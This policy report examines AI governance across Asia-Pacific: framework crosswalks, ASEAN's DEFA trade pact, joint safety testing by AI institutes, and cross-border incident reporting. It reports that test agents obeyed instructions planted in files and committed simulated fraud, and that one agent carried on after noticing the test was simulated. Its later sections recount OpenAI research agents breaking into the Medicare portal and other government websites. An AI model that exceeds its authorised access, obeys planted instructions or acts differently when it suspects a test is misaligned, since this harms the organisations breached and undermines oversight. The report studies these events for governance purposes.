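A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. The governments that draw it up agree on how their texts correspond but keep their own rules. In October 2023 Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a crosswalk between AI Verify, Singapore's framework and toolkit for testing AI systems, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both frameworks are voluntary. AI Verify combines software tests for a few properties, such as fairness and robustness, with checks of a company's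 procedures. NIST's framework lists results that an organisation should achieve, grouped under the headings govern, map, measure and manage.

Human oversight appears in both:

| | AI Verify | NIST AI Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Core wording | Oversight and control measures with "humans-in-the-loop at the appropriate juncture" | Processes for human oversight that are "defined, assessed, and documented" in line with the organisation's policies |
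| Evidence | The company answers a checklist and supplies documents | The organisation chooses its own evidence |
| Stopping the system | Falls under "control measures" | A separate item calls for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that misbehaves |

Suppose a bank in Singapore uses AI to screen loan applications and has an officer review every refusal. For AI Verify, the bank describes the review and supplies the written procedure and the officers' training records. If an American partner later asks whether the bank follows NIST's framework, the bank can send most of the same file, because both frameworks include the basic duty to define and document human oversight.

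The table leaves out the standard used to judge oversight. NIST's wording measures oversight against the organisation's own policies, so a bank could meet it by reviewing one refusal in a thousand if that was its policy. Someone checking the same bank under AI Verify might object that the officer steps in at the wrong point, though Singapore's wording lets the company decide what is appropriate. The table cannot show whether the two judgements would agree. A careless match could also leave out the duty to be able to stop the system, which NIST lists separately from oversight.

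Neither framework sets a time within which a person must be able to intervene. That may not matter much for loan refusals, which a bank can reverse the next morning, but it matters a great deal for AI agents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only hours. A company could document a weekly review of its agents' activity and satisfy the wording of both frameworks, yet still discover a break-in too late. NIST's framework also calls on organisations to tell affected communities about incidents, but it sets no deadline and names no authority.

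Crosswalks also go out of date when either framework changes. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's framework. After such a revision, less of NIST's text would match AI Verify's principle on inclusive growth and on social and environmental well-being. Someone has to update the crosswalk after each change, and a company that relies on the old version may not notice that it is outdated.

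### Trade agreements and DEFA

When governments include AI provisions in a trade agreement, they make commitments to one another under international law, but how strongly those commitments bind them depends on the wording. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed in 2020, commits its members to "endeavour to promote" the adoption of ethical frameworks for AI. A government can meet this commitment by trying, even if it fails, and it would be hard to prove that a government had tried too little.

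ASEAN's own digital trade agreement, DEFA, is much larger. Trade ministers from all 11 members signed it in Metro Manila on 14 November 2026, after talks that began in September 2023. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, describes it as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on subjects including data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. Singapore's trade ministry said DEFA would enter into force 180 days after the signing (13 May 2027) and replace ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

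That date may slip, because a ministry can't guarantee it if a parliament has to vote first. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*, written before the signing, reports that members were expected to ratify the agreement within 180 days. Rafitrandi and Setiawan also treat ratification as a condition of the agreement's success.

The text of DEFA was still secret when the ministers signed it. As of 15 November, no source had published the text or the procedure for ratifying it, according to *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. Civil society groups had urged ASEAN in September to release the text and strengthen its safeguards for privacy and workers, according to Liang (2026), in *Civil society groups question ASEAN’s digital economy pact*. Labour groups repeated the complaint about secrecy the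 day after the signing, according to *DEFA*, a page on the agreement by the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune. DEFA's requirements on AI, data and cybersecurity therefore have to be inferred from officials' remarks and analyses written during the talks.

ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), the plan for the talks, places AI under cooperation on "emerging topics" and aims only at ways for regulators to work together. JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), written in November 2025 for Japan's trade promotion agency, predicted that the AI provisions would encourage the sharing of good practice but would not be binding. It advised Japanese companies to treat them as political commitments.

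The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN's Pathway Toward DEFA* (2026) reports that DEFA negotiators had agreed 24 articles, or 73 per cent of the core provisions, by October 2025. Data flows, payments, personal data and digital identity were still open. The provisions on AI and other emerging technologies were largely finished, which the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada attributes to their low regulatory sensitivity. Members probably agreed on AI early because the clauses required little of them.

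Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that countries willing to ease data transfers in particular sectors could go ahead together, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. JETRO expected the exceptions to free data transfer to resemble those in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement between ASEAN members and five other countries, including China and Japan. That agreement lets each government decide for itself whether a restriction on data is necessary.

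With such an exception in DEFA, Malaysia would have little basis for a challenge if Indonesia refused on security grounds to hand over an AI agent's logs.

JETRO expected DEFA's cybersecurity clauses to include arrangements for sharing information and cooperating on incidents, but no common security standards. It also thought that practical cooperation would happen between pairs of countries, because members' abilities vary so widely. These clauses may still be DEFA's most useful for containment, since they could give an official a legal basis for warning a neighbouring country.

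One expected provision of DEFA could make containment harder. JETRO reported that the agreement would protect companies from having to disclose their source code, with an exception for national security. Companies want this protection because they fear a government will leak their code to competitors. But a regulator investigating why a hospital's AI system failed might then have to argue that a medical accident was a matter of national security before it could see the code.

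#### Whether anyone can enforce it

DEFA is binding, but it could be hard to hold a government to it. ASEAN's general protocol for settling economic disputes (ASEAN, 2019), in force since June 2022, lets one member bring a case against another. Whether it applies to DEFA depends on DEFA's text, which is unpublished. Even if it does, only governments can bring cases, and ASEAN's members never used the protocol's 2004 predecessor. A panel could perhaps rule on a clear promise to let data cross borders, but it would struggle to find that a member had cooperated too little on AI.

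The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expects DEFA to rely more on coordination, training and gradual implementation than on formal disputes. DEFA follows the "ASEAN minus X" approach, which Gan defends by arguing that ASEAN need not move at the pace of its slowest member. This approach could also leave the slowest members, which JETRO thought might need five to ten years, outside an arrangement when an incident reaches them.

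The first changes companies notice will probably have little to do with AI. Gan named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as possible early projects. Analysts quoted in China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026) would judge DEFA by whether members can respond to the risks of technologies such as AI. The early projects won't help much with those risks, although reliable business identities might help investigators trace who ran a harmful system.

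### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's test results or certificates in place of its own. This is a much larger commitment than matching the text of two countries' rules, because officials in Jakarta would be admitting a product based on tests by a laboratory in Seoul. Mutual recognition also saves companies the most, since they can test a product once and sell it in both markets.

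Asia-Pacific economies have made their national rules work together for products simpler than AI. APEC's arrangement for telecoms equipment dates from 1998 and has two phases. In the first, a regulator accepts test reports from approved foreign laboratories but still decides for itself whether to certify the equipment. In the second, it accepts the foreign certificate as well. Each economy chooses whether to take part and which phases to adopt. Singapore also has mutual recognition agreements with Finland, Germany and South Korea covering security labels for consumer devices such as smart cameras.

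A smart camera is easier to certify than an AI model because a laboratory can check that the camera has the security features its maker lists. An AI model can behave differently after an update, or when a customer connects it to new tools, so its certificate may no longer be accurate. Few governments in the region require a general-purpose model to pass an official test before it goes on sale, so there are few test results for their neighbours to recognise. China requires security assessments for many public generative AI services, but these partly check whether the output is politically acceptable, and a foreign regulator would have no use for that result.

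Mutual recognition is also the arrangement most likely to break down after an accident. If an AI model certified in Korea caused blackouts in Indonesia, the Indonesian minister would have to explain why nobody there had tested it. The safest political response would be to suspend recognition, and companies would again have to test everything twice. An agreement can guard against this by letting the importing country run spot checks and withdraw acceptance of a single product without suspending the rest of the agreement.

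### How similar the rules have to be

Turobov and colleagues, at Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, argue that countries can cooperate well even when their rules are quite different. They collected 327 official documents on AI from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20, a forum of major economies. They used a large language model for a first sort by theme, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand, and finally mapped how the themes connect.

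All four bodies prioritise the same ten themes, including digital transformation, education and skills, and international cooperation, but they differ in their methods. To reduce algorithmic bias, for instance, APEC favours its sandboxes, while the African Union wants training data that represents African cultures. Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can achieve the same result, and conclude that effective governance does not need identical laws. They also argue that training can replace punishment, because members help one another to comply.

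The study is good evidence of what these bodies have promised, but it cannot show that their methods work equally well, because it relies on official documents, including press releases, that don't record what companies did. Showing that two rules reduce bias by the same amount would require measuring bias in both places. The study also says at one point that ASEAN mandates fairness safeguards and elsewhere that its standards are voluntary, a difference that would matter to a company deciding whether to spend money on a safeguard.

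Critics of soft rules would say that companies follow them only while compliance is easy. Rafitrandi and Setiawan find that many of the region's digital initiatives rely on voluntary compliance, which is not always backed by enforcement. A case involving frontier AI developers supports this view, though little was at stake. In Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies made voluntary safety commitments, which included being open about how they carried them out. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the document describing its safety tests. Google called the early release experimental. It published the document after public criticism, so the commitment had some effect, but outsiders had no way to enforce it during those three weeks.

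Cross-border payments are the best evidence on the other side. Travellers from several ASEAN countries can pay in a neighbouring country by scanning a QR code with their own bank's app. Rafitrandi and Setiawan describe how central banks adopted a common policy framework in 2019, built links between pairs of countries, and in 2022 brought five of them into a wider scheme. The countries had to align technical standards and business rules but did not need identical banking laws. Everyone involved had something to gain, since shops wanted the customers and banks wanted the transactions.

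A company or government that reports an AI incident risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries. Training would help officials who want to send a warning but don't know how, but not companies that understand their duty and would rather keep quiet.

The Bennett School's claim therefore holds better for some rules than for others. Thailand and Japan can reduce bias in hiring software by different methods, and neither suffers much if the other's method is worse. Countries have less room to differ on rules that govern what passes between them. If one government requires a report within six hours and its neighbour lets companies wait until they have finished investigating, the neighbour's warnings will arrive late however good its other AI rules are. For these few cross-border rules, a common deadline and a penalty for missing it would help more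 than agreement on all seven of ASEAN's principles.

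## Testing AI systems jointly and accepting each other's results

A regulator who accepts a foreign test result assumes that domestic testers would have reached much the same conclusion. Governments can check that assumption through joint testing, in which bodies from several countries test the same AI system using an agreed method. Most experience with joint testing comes from a network of ten members, including the AI institutes of Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

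The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. Its other members are Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. Singapore is the only ASEAN country in the network, and neither China nor India belongs.

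The network's members have published three rounds of joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a test of chatbots in ten languages in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. In November 2026, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for a later round for *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and found none, so the newest shared results describe models that are well over a year old. In July 2026, members met in Seoul as they completed the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable and record what happened.

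### How the agent test worked

In the July 2025 test, Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the other, on cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

The institutes chose to test for fraud because criminals already use AI to write phishing emails, and for data leaks because companies are giving agents access to customers' data. They then chose three kinds of task. In some, the user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request is innocent, but a file that the agent opens contains a planted instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. In the rest, the innocent request itself contains a trap, such as a list of tweets to post, one of which includes a password.

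Most tasks came from public test sets written for chatbots or agents. The testers reworded questions as instructions, so that "how can I do this" became "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. The institutes translated 156 tasks and 132 software tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Translating the tools caused more problems than translating the tasks. For example, if a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to safety. Manual checks missed some of these errors.

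A model's behaviour depends partly on its temperature, which controls how random its output is, and on how many attempts and how much text it is allowed. For the cyberattack strand, the British, European and Australian testers agreed on a baseline temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Each institute then changed one setting at a time.

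Singapore used Moonshot, an open-source toolkit, to run the main fraud and leak tests. It tested two models as agents, a large one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights, but the report names neither. All the tools were simulated, so no real money moved when an agent "transferred" stolen funds. A British test a year later showed the risk of giving agents real access. In 10 of 122 runs with open internet access, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

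Two other models read the full record of what the agent planned, did and finally answered, and marked it as a pass or a fail. People fluent in each language marked the same records, and Singapore left the models' verdicts off the human graders' sheets to avoid influencing them.

*Comparing institutes.* A second institute can repeat a test exactly, to see whether the result holds, or vary it, to see what the result depends on. The Asia-Pacific members did some of both across the two rounds of 2025:

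| Institute | Language test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the test and ran it in all ten languages | Led the fraud and leak strand and ran its main tests |
| Japan | Ran its own test in Japanese | Marked the Japanese answers and checked the English marking |
| South Korea | Marked the Korean answers | Marked the Korean answers; varied temperature and model size |
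| Australia | Ran its own test in Mandarin Chinese | Checked the English marking; ran cyberattack tests |

South Korea tested the large model at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with five runs at each, and found no significant change in how safely it behaved. If a regulator finds a large difference between the results in two reports, a small difference in temperature would probably not explain it.

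### What the institutes found

In the fraud and leak strand, the larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of about 46 per cent. The smaller one passed between 14 and 35 per cent, with a mean of about 23 per cent. The larger model's average failure rate of more than half greatly overstates how often it was unsafe, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request and, on some tasks, if it couldn't get the tools to work. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks broke down in execution.

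Averaged over both models, the pass rate was slightly higher in English than in the other languages, at about 40 per cent, but the smaller model did no better in English. Few of the gaps between languages are large enough to rely on, because Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once, and with 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

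The automated judges were a bigger problem. One disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Seah and colleagues trace it to several causes:

- The judge misread the task. Asked to assess an agent told to move money from stolen accounts, both judges classed the request as harmless.
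- The judge was more forgiving of partial harm. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, which people marked as a fail and some judges as a pass.
- The judge contradicted itself, noting that the agent had started the task and then recording an "outright refusal".

The automated judges were usually more lenient than people, though in Mandarin both judges were stricter. A country that relied on automated grading could therefore pass a model that its own citizens would have failed.

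In the cyberattack strand, testers gave two open models 79 hacking exercises from one public set, with ten attempts at each. One model solved 45 of the exercises on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 39. Two institutes that tried each exercise only once could therefore easily report different scores without either making a mistake. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five would have been nearly as informative as ten. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference. The choice of test set mattered more than any setting, as both models did far worse on a second set of 40 professional-level exercises.

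The earlier language test covered chatbots rather than agents, and the models did much better. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Translators produced more than 6,000 new prompts from it. Human markers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's.

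The models mostly did slightly worse in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. They did worst on jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But on privacy, English scored 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below it for the other, so a government can't assume that models will do worse in its own language.

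Human markers and the automated judge disagreed most in Japanese, on 18.9 per cent of answers, usually because the model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the sample would need. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human marker did not.

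Some disagreements came from differences in law rather than in marking. Canada's testers pointed out that a prompt meant to get the model to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense in Canada, where the copyright had expired. The same grade could not be right for both Canada and a country where the poem was still protected.

### Reading a small difference

In an invented example, an institute gives a chatbot 200 prompts in Malay and 200 in Thai, and counts 6 unsafe answers in Malay and 14 in Thai. The standard error measures how far a rate may be off by chance, and is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a rate *p* from *n* trials. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

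| | Malay | Thai | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 6 of 200 | 14 of 200 | 8 |
| Rate | 3.0% | 7.0% | 4.0 points |
| Standard error | 1.2 points | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 95% interval | 0.6% to 5.4% | 3.5% to 10.5% | −0.3 to 8.3 points |

The formula is rough when the counts are this low. The Wilson method, which handles them better, gives 1.4 to 6.4 per cent for Malay and 4.2 to 11.4 per cent for Thai.

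The Thai rate is more than double the Malay one, but the interval for the difference just includes zero, so by the usual standard a regulator cannot conclude that the chatbot is less safe in Thai. She also cannot conclude that it is equally safe, because the true gap could be as large as eight points. The sensible response is to order more trials. If 1,000 prompts in each language gave the same two rates, the interval would run from 2.1 to 5.9 points, and she could say with some confidence that the chatbot was less safe in Thai.

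She may not need the comparison. If her country's rules allowed at most 2 per cent unsafe answers, the whole Thai interval would be above the limit, so she could already fail the system in Thai. The Malay result would not be enough to decide whether the system met the limit in Malay.

All of this assumes the grading is right. A judge that misgraded 5 per cent of the answers would get 10 out of 200 wrong in each language, more than the eight answers that separate Malay from Thai. The judges in the agent test disagreed with people at least 15 per cent of the time. Before arguing about the statistics, the regulator should have people fluent in both languages read all 20 unsafe answers and a sample of the rest.

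### What a country needs before it accepts a result

A passing result alone is of little use to officials in another country. To judge whether it applies at home, they need to know which version of the model the institute tested, which settings and tools it used, what counted as a pass, and how many attempts it made. Ideally they would also get the full records, so that their own staff could regrade a sample. Regrading would take much less work than repeating the test, and it would have caught many of the disputed grades in both 2025 rounds.

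Institutes have good reasons not to share everything about their evaluations. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive material such as tasks on biological weapons or prompts that defeat safeguards. Publishing test questions can also make them less useful, because developers may end up training models on them. A country receiving the results would then have to take some of the evidence on trust, which is easier if its testers have worked with the institute before.

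The United States has so far disclosed much less. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 3 August 2026 the White House announced it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but did not release the document, the measures it uses or a starting date. A regulator in Seoul or Tokyo who heard that a model had passed would therefore not know what it had been tested for. The United States helped lead the pilot round but did not take part in the agent test. The US testing centre has promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

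A country can take part in a joint test without becoming able to repeat it. Adan and colleagues examined every member's role in all three rounds and found that the institutes leading each round also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote tasks, translated, and marked answers, but the published reports don't record it running a model in any round. They don't record Canada running one either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The reports also don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand of the work.

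Their advice matters for Southeast Asia, where most governments would probably join as Kenya did, by contributing a language. In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a similar multilingual exercise focused on the Asia-Pacific, in which people tried to provoke AI models into harmful answers specific to their own cultures. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that the results helped build new tests.

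### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

On 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration to create the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE). The network is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, proposed the network after a feasibility study and offered to host a permanent secretariat.

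The ASEAN AI Safety Network plans to advise ASEAN's digital officials, build members' skills, promote research and encourage companies to adopt AI safely, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), an announcement by the Malaysian government agency MyDIGITAL. These plans do not include running tests, but members could still use the network to agree on which foreign test results to trust, since it is supposed to support common safeguards.

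ASEAN leaders signed the declaration on the AI Safety Network without settling its funding or staffing. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the declaration left ministers to work out how the network would operate and be funded sustainably, with Malaysia drafting the proposal. MyDIGITAL's announcement mentions partners from industry, universities and foreign governments but gives no budget or staff numbers. Malaysia's offer to host the secretariat is the only firm contribution in either account.

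The ASEAN AI Safety Network's start date has slipped. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, at first promised a headquarters in Kuala Lumpur early in 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). In January, ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the declaration and Gobind confirmed the location (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026). In May, slides published by Development Asia (2026) still listed the launch for sometime in 2026. On 18 July, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, told other governments in Shanghai that the network "will be formally established within this year" (Kao, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

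Nine months after the declaration, the network had endorsements and a host city, but it did not formally exist and had tested nothing. It may get more attention in 2027, when Singapore chairs ASEAN. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, plans to use the chair to bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together. Singapore also has the region's most experienced testers, though the secretariat will be in Malaysia.

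### Three offers in one week

Three of the international network's members made offers to ASEAN at its summit in Manila in November 2026. On 16 November Albanese announced Australia's digital package, which would develop AI safety standards, reduce regulatory and technical barriers, and train digital workers. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed an AI Companionship Initiative the same day. On 17 November Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security.

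Japan's offer is the closest to joint testing, at least in name. Takaichi presented it as a response to new dangers from AI's rapid development, according to *ASEAN* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. ASEAN had asked for something similar at an earlier meeting with Japan in Hanoi, where Kao proposed that the two sides work on safe and reliable AI through the ASEAN AI Safety Network, according to the same report. Japan's institute has already run a joint test in Japanese, and Japan will have an obvious partner if the network opens.

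Lee's proposal is more about sharing the benefits of AI. In *Lee pledges to expand AI, cultural cooperation with ASEAN*, Yi (2026) reports that he promised South Korea would take the lead in ensuring that everyone gains from the technology, but does not mention testing. Australia's offer does include safety standards, but Australia has only promised an AI bill so far, so its officials would be helping ASEAN write standards while still writing their own.

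None of the three leaders is reported to have named a sum, a number of staff or a first project, so ASEAN members cannot yet plan a test around these announcements. The announcements might still lead to something, as an earlier proposal by Lee did. A year before the summit, he proposed closer work between Korean police and ASEANAPOL, the regional police body. By November 2026 this had become a project with working groups on online scams, training and visits to national anti-scam centres. A comparable result for AI would be a first joint test by the end of 2027, for example in Indonesian and Vietnamese, with a named institute paying for the computing.

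### Assurance for power, transport and hospitals

The tests so far have dealt with general-purpose models. In 2025 the consultancy Protostar Strategy proposed that countries in the region make their testing and documentation of AI in critical infrastructure interoperable. A power company in Indonesia could then use evidence that an Australian company had already collected about a forecasting tool, and test only what differed.

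Tobias Feakin, a former Australian ambassador for cyber affairs, wrote the report, drawing on workshops with officials and companies in Australia, India, Indonesia and Singapore, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Critical infrastructure in Indo-Pacific face growing AI risks*. Feakin finds Singapore's governance the most advanced and the easiest for others to copy. Australia concentrates on resilience but has no AI-specific assurance framework. India's rules are fragmented, and in Indonesia innovation is outpacing governance. He warns that attackers can exploit the gaps between national approaches.

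Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, commissioned the report, with the American chambers of commerce in the four countries as partners. The company sells protection against the dangers the report describes, and the recommendation that governments and companies share the governance of critical systems would give firms like it a say in the rules. This interest doesn't make the diagnosis wrong, and Adan and colleagues, who don't share it, also find that too few bodies can test AI systems independently. But the report's claims of urgency need other evidence, both because of the company's interest and because workshops with officials and companies reveal what participants fear rather than how often systems fail.

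The proposal is also vague about who would do the work. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the Future*, it would use ASEAN, the Quad and AUKUS, a defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of these bodies includes all four countries that Feakin studied. Indonesia and Singapore are in ASEAN, and Australia and India are in the Quad. A shared assurance scheme would therefore need either a new agreement between the two pairs of countries or a standard that companies in all four adopted without such an agreement.

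The Tech for Good Institute's *Promoting Regional Cooperation for Responsible AI Deployment* suggests a narrower arrangement of regular meetings, joint assessments and mutual recognition among the national AI offices of Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. This looks easier to start because all six countries are already in ASEAN.

### What joint tests miss

The institutes have mostly tested models that anyone can get. Both models in the language test had open weights, as did both in the cyberattack strand. Developers of the most capable models, however, decide who may examine them before release and how closely. Leading AI companies have now committed to giving outside evaluators access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. A test after release comes too late for a Southeast Asian government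 to influence the developer's decision, but the government can still use the results to advise local hospitals and banks on what to avoid. Joint testing could improve its position if the developer faced one request from ten governments instead of ten separate requests.

Testers are scarce everywhere, especially in the languages where they are most needed. In the language test, most languages had only a few human markers, with limited cross-checking. The Tech for Good Institute reports that 85 per cent of organisations in Southeast Asia's six largest economies struggle to find AI specialists, so a new testing body in Jakarta or Hanoi would compete with banks for the same people. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision a test will inform, then start with a quick version and go deeper only if it finds something. Joint testing also reduces the staff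 needed, because participants share translation and software, and it introduces engineers who may need to contact one another in a crisis.

The hardest failures to catch are those that depend on where a system is installed. In the agent test, a simulated search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept the site's usual search commands, and agents' searches failed because they kept using them. In that case the test tool was unusual, but an agent could easily score well in a standard test and then fail at a power company with twenty-year-old control software.

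Some agents also noticed that the scenario was simulated. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while saying that people should use "such simulations responsibly". Nobody can tell from that record whether the agent would have refused a genuine request. More realistic tools would help, but connecting them to real systems would bring back the danger the simulation was meant to avoid.

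Singapore's institute has argued for testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. For a grid operator in the Philippines, that would mean testing the forecasting tool with the operator's own weather data, control software and staff-granted permissions. The operator could learn from tests by institutes in Singapore and Japan how the underlying model handles planted instructions or Tagalog commands, but not what happens when a local sensor sends readings in the wrong unit.

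## Reporting an AI incident to another country

Tests will not catch every failure, so governments also need to hear quickly when an AI system run from abroad causes an incident on their territory. In the best-documented case so far, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government found out almost three months later, and only because OpenAI sent an email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the break-in as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

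### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal research model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

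In November the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the following timeline from them:

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
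| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the flaw is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
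| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach, from 18 June to 9 September in US time, or from 19 June to 10 September in Australian time. Many accounts give the delay as 84 days, among them Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). That figure counts from 18 June, the date Albanese gave for the breach, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), but it ends on the Australian date of the email.

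OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach, in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It could not have reported the breach before finding it, though it can be blamed for not watching more closely. The remaining 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew what its agent had done. On 5 September, within those 29 days, OpenAI said publicly that incidents of this kind needed more transparency. It was responding to news that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Services Australia heard about its own case five days later.

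The government then lost time too. The email went unread for more than 35 hours. Staff began to assess it on a Friday afternoon and started checking whether the flaw was real on the Monday. The country's cyber security coordinator heard of it nine days after the email arrived. If the same agent had also been inside a government server in Jakarta or Wellington, a warning from Canberra would have come at least as late.

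The documents also show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The opposition's Andrew Hastie accused the government of lacking transparency, according to 2GB's *'Why now?'* (2026).

Services Australia had not detected the intrusion and might never have done so. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted this when a member of parliament put it to him in October, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The Australian government's whole response therefore depended on a foreign company's decision to write to it.

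When Albanese announced the Medicare portal breach, officials thought it might have affected three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (SBS News, 2026) reported that OpenAI later named the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare as targets. By early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites.

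### What is disputed and what is agreed

Albanese called the incident a hack, which is a fair word for the method. According to OpenAI's own email to Services Australia, the model could send commands through the portal's public query page and get the server to run them, with no account or password. Security engineers would call that a break-in whatever the server held, though Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". Novaknown objects that "hack" makes the event sound worse than it was, because the portal exists to give statistics to anyone without a login, but the email is better evidence. The word may also suggest a human intruder, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant the agent to do this.

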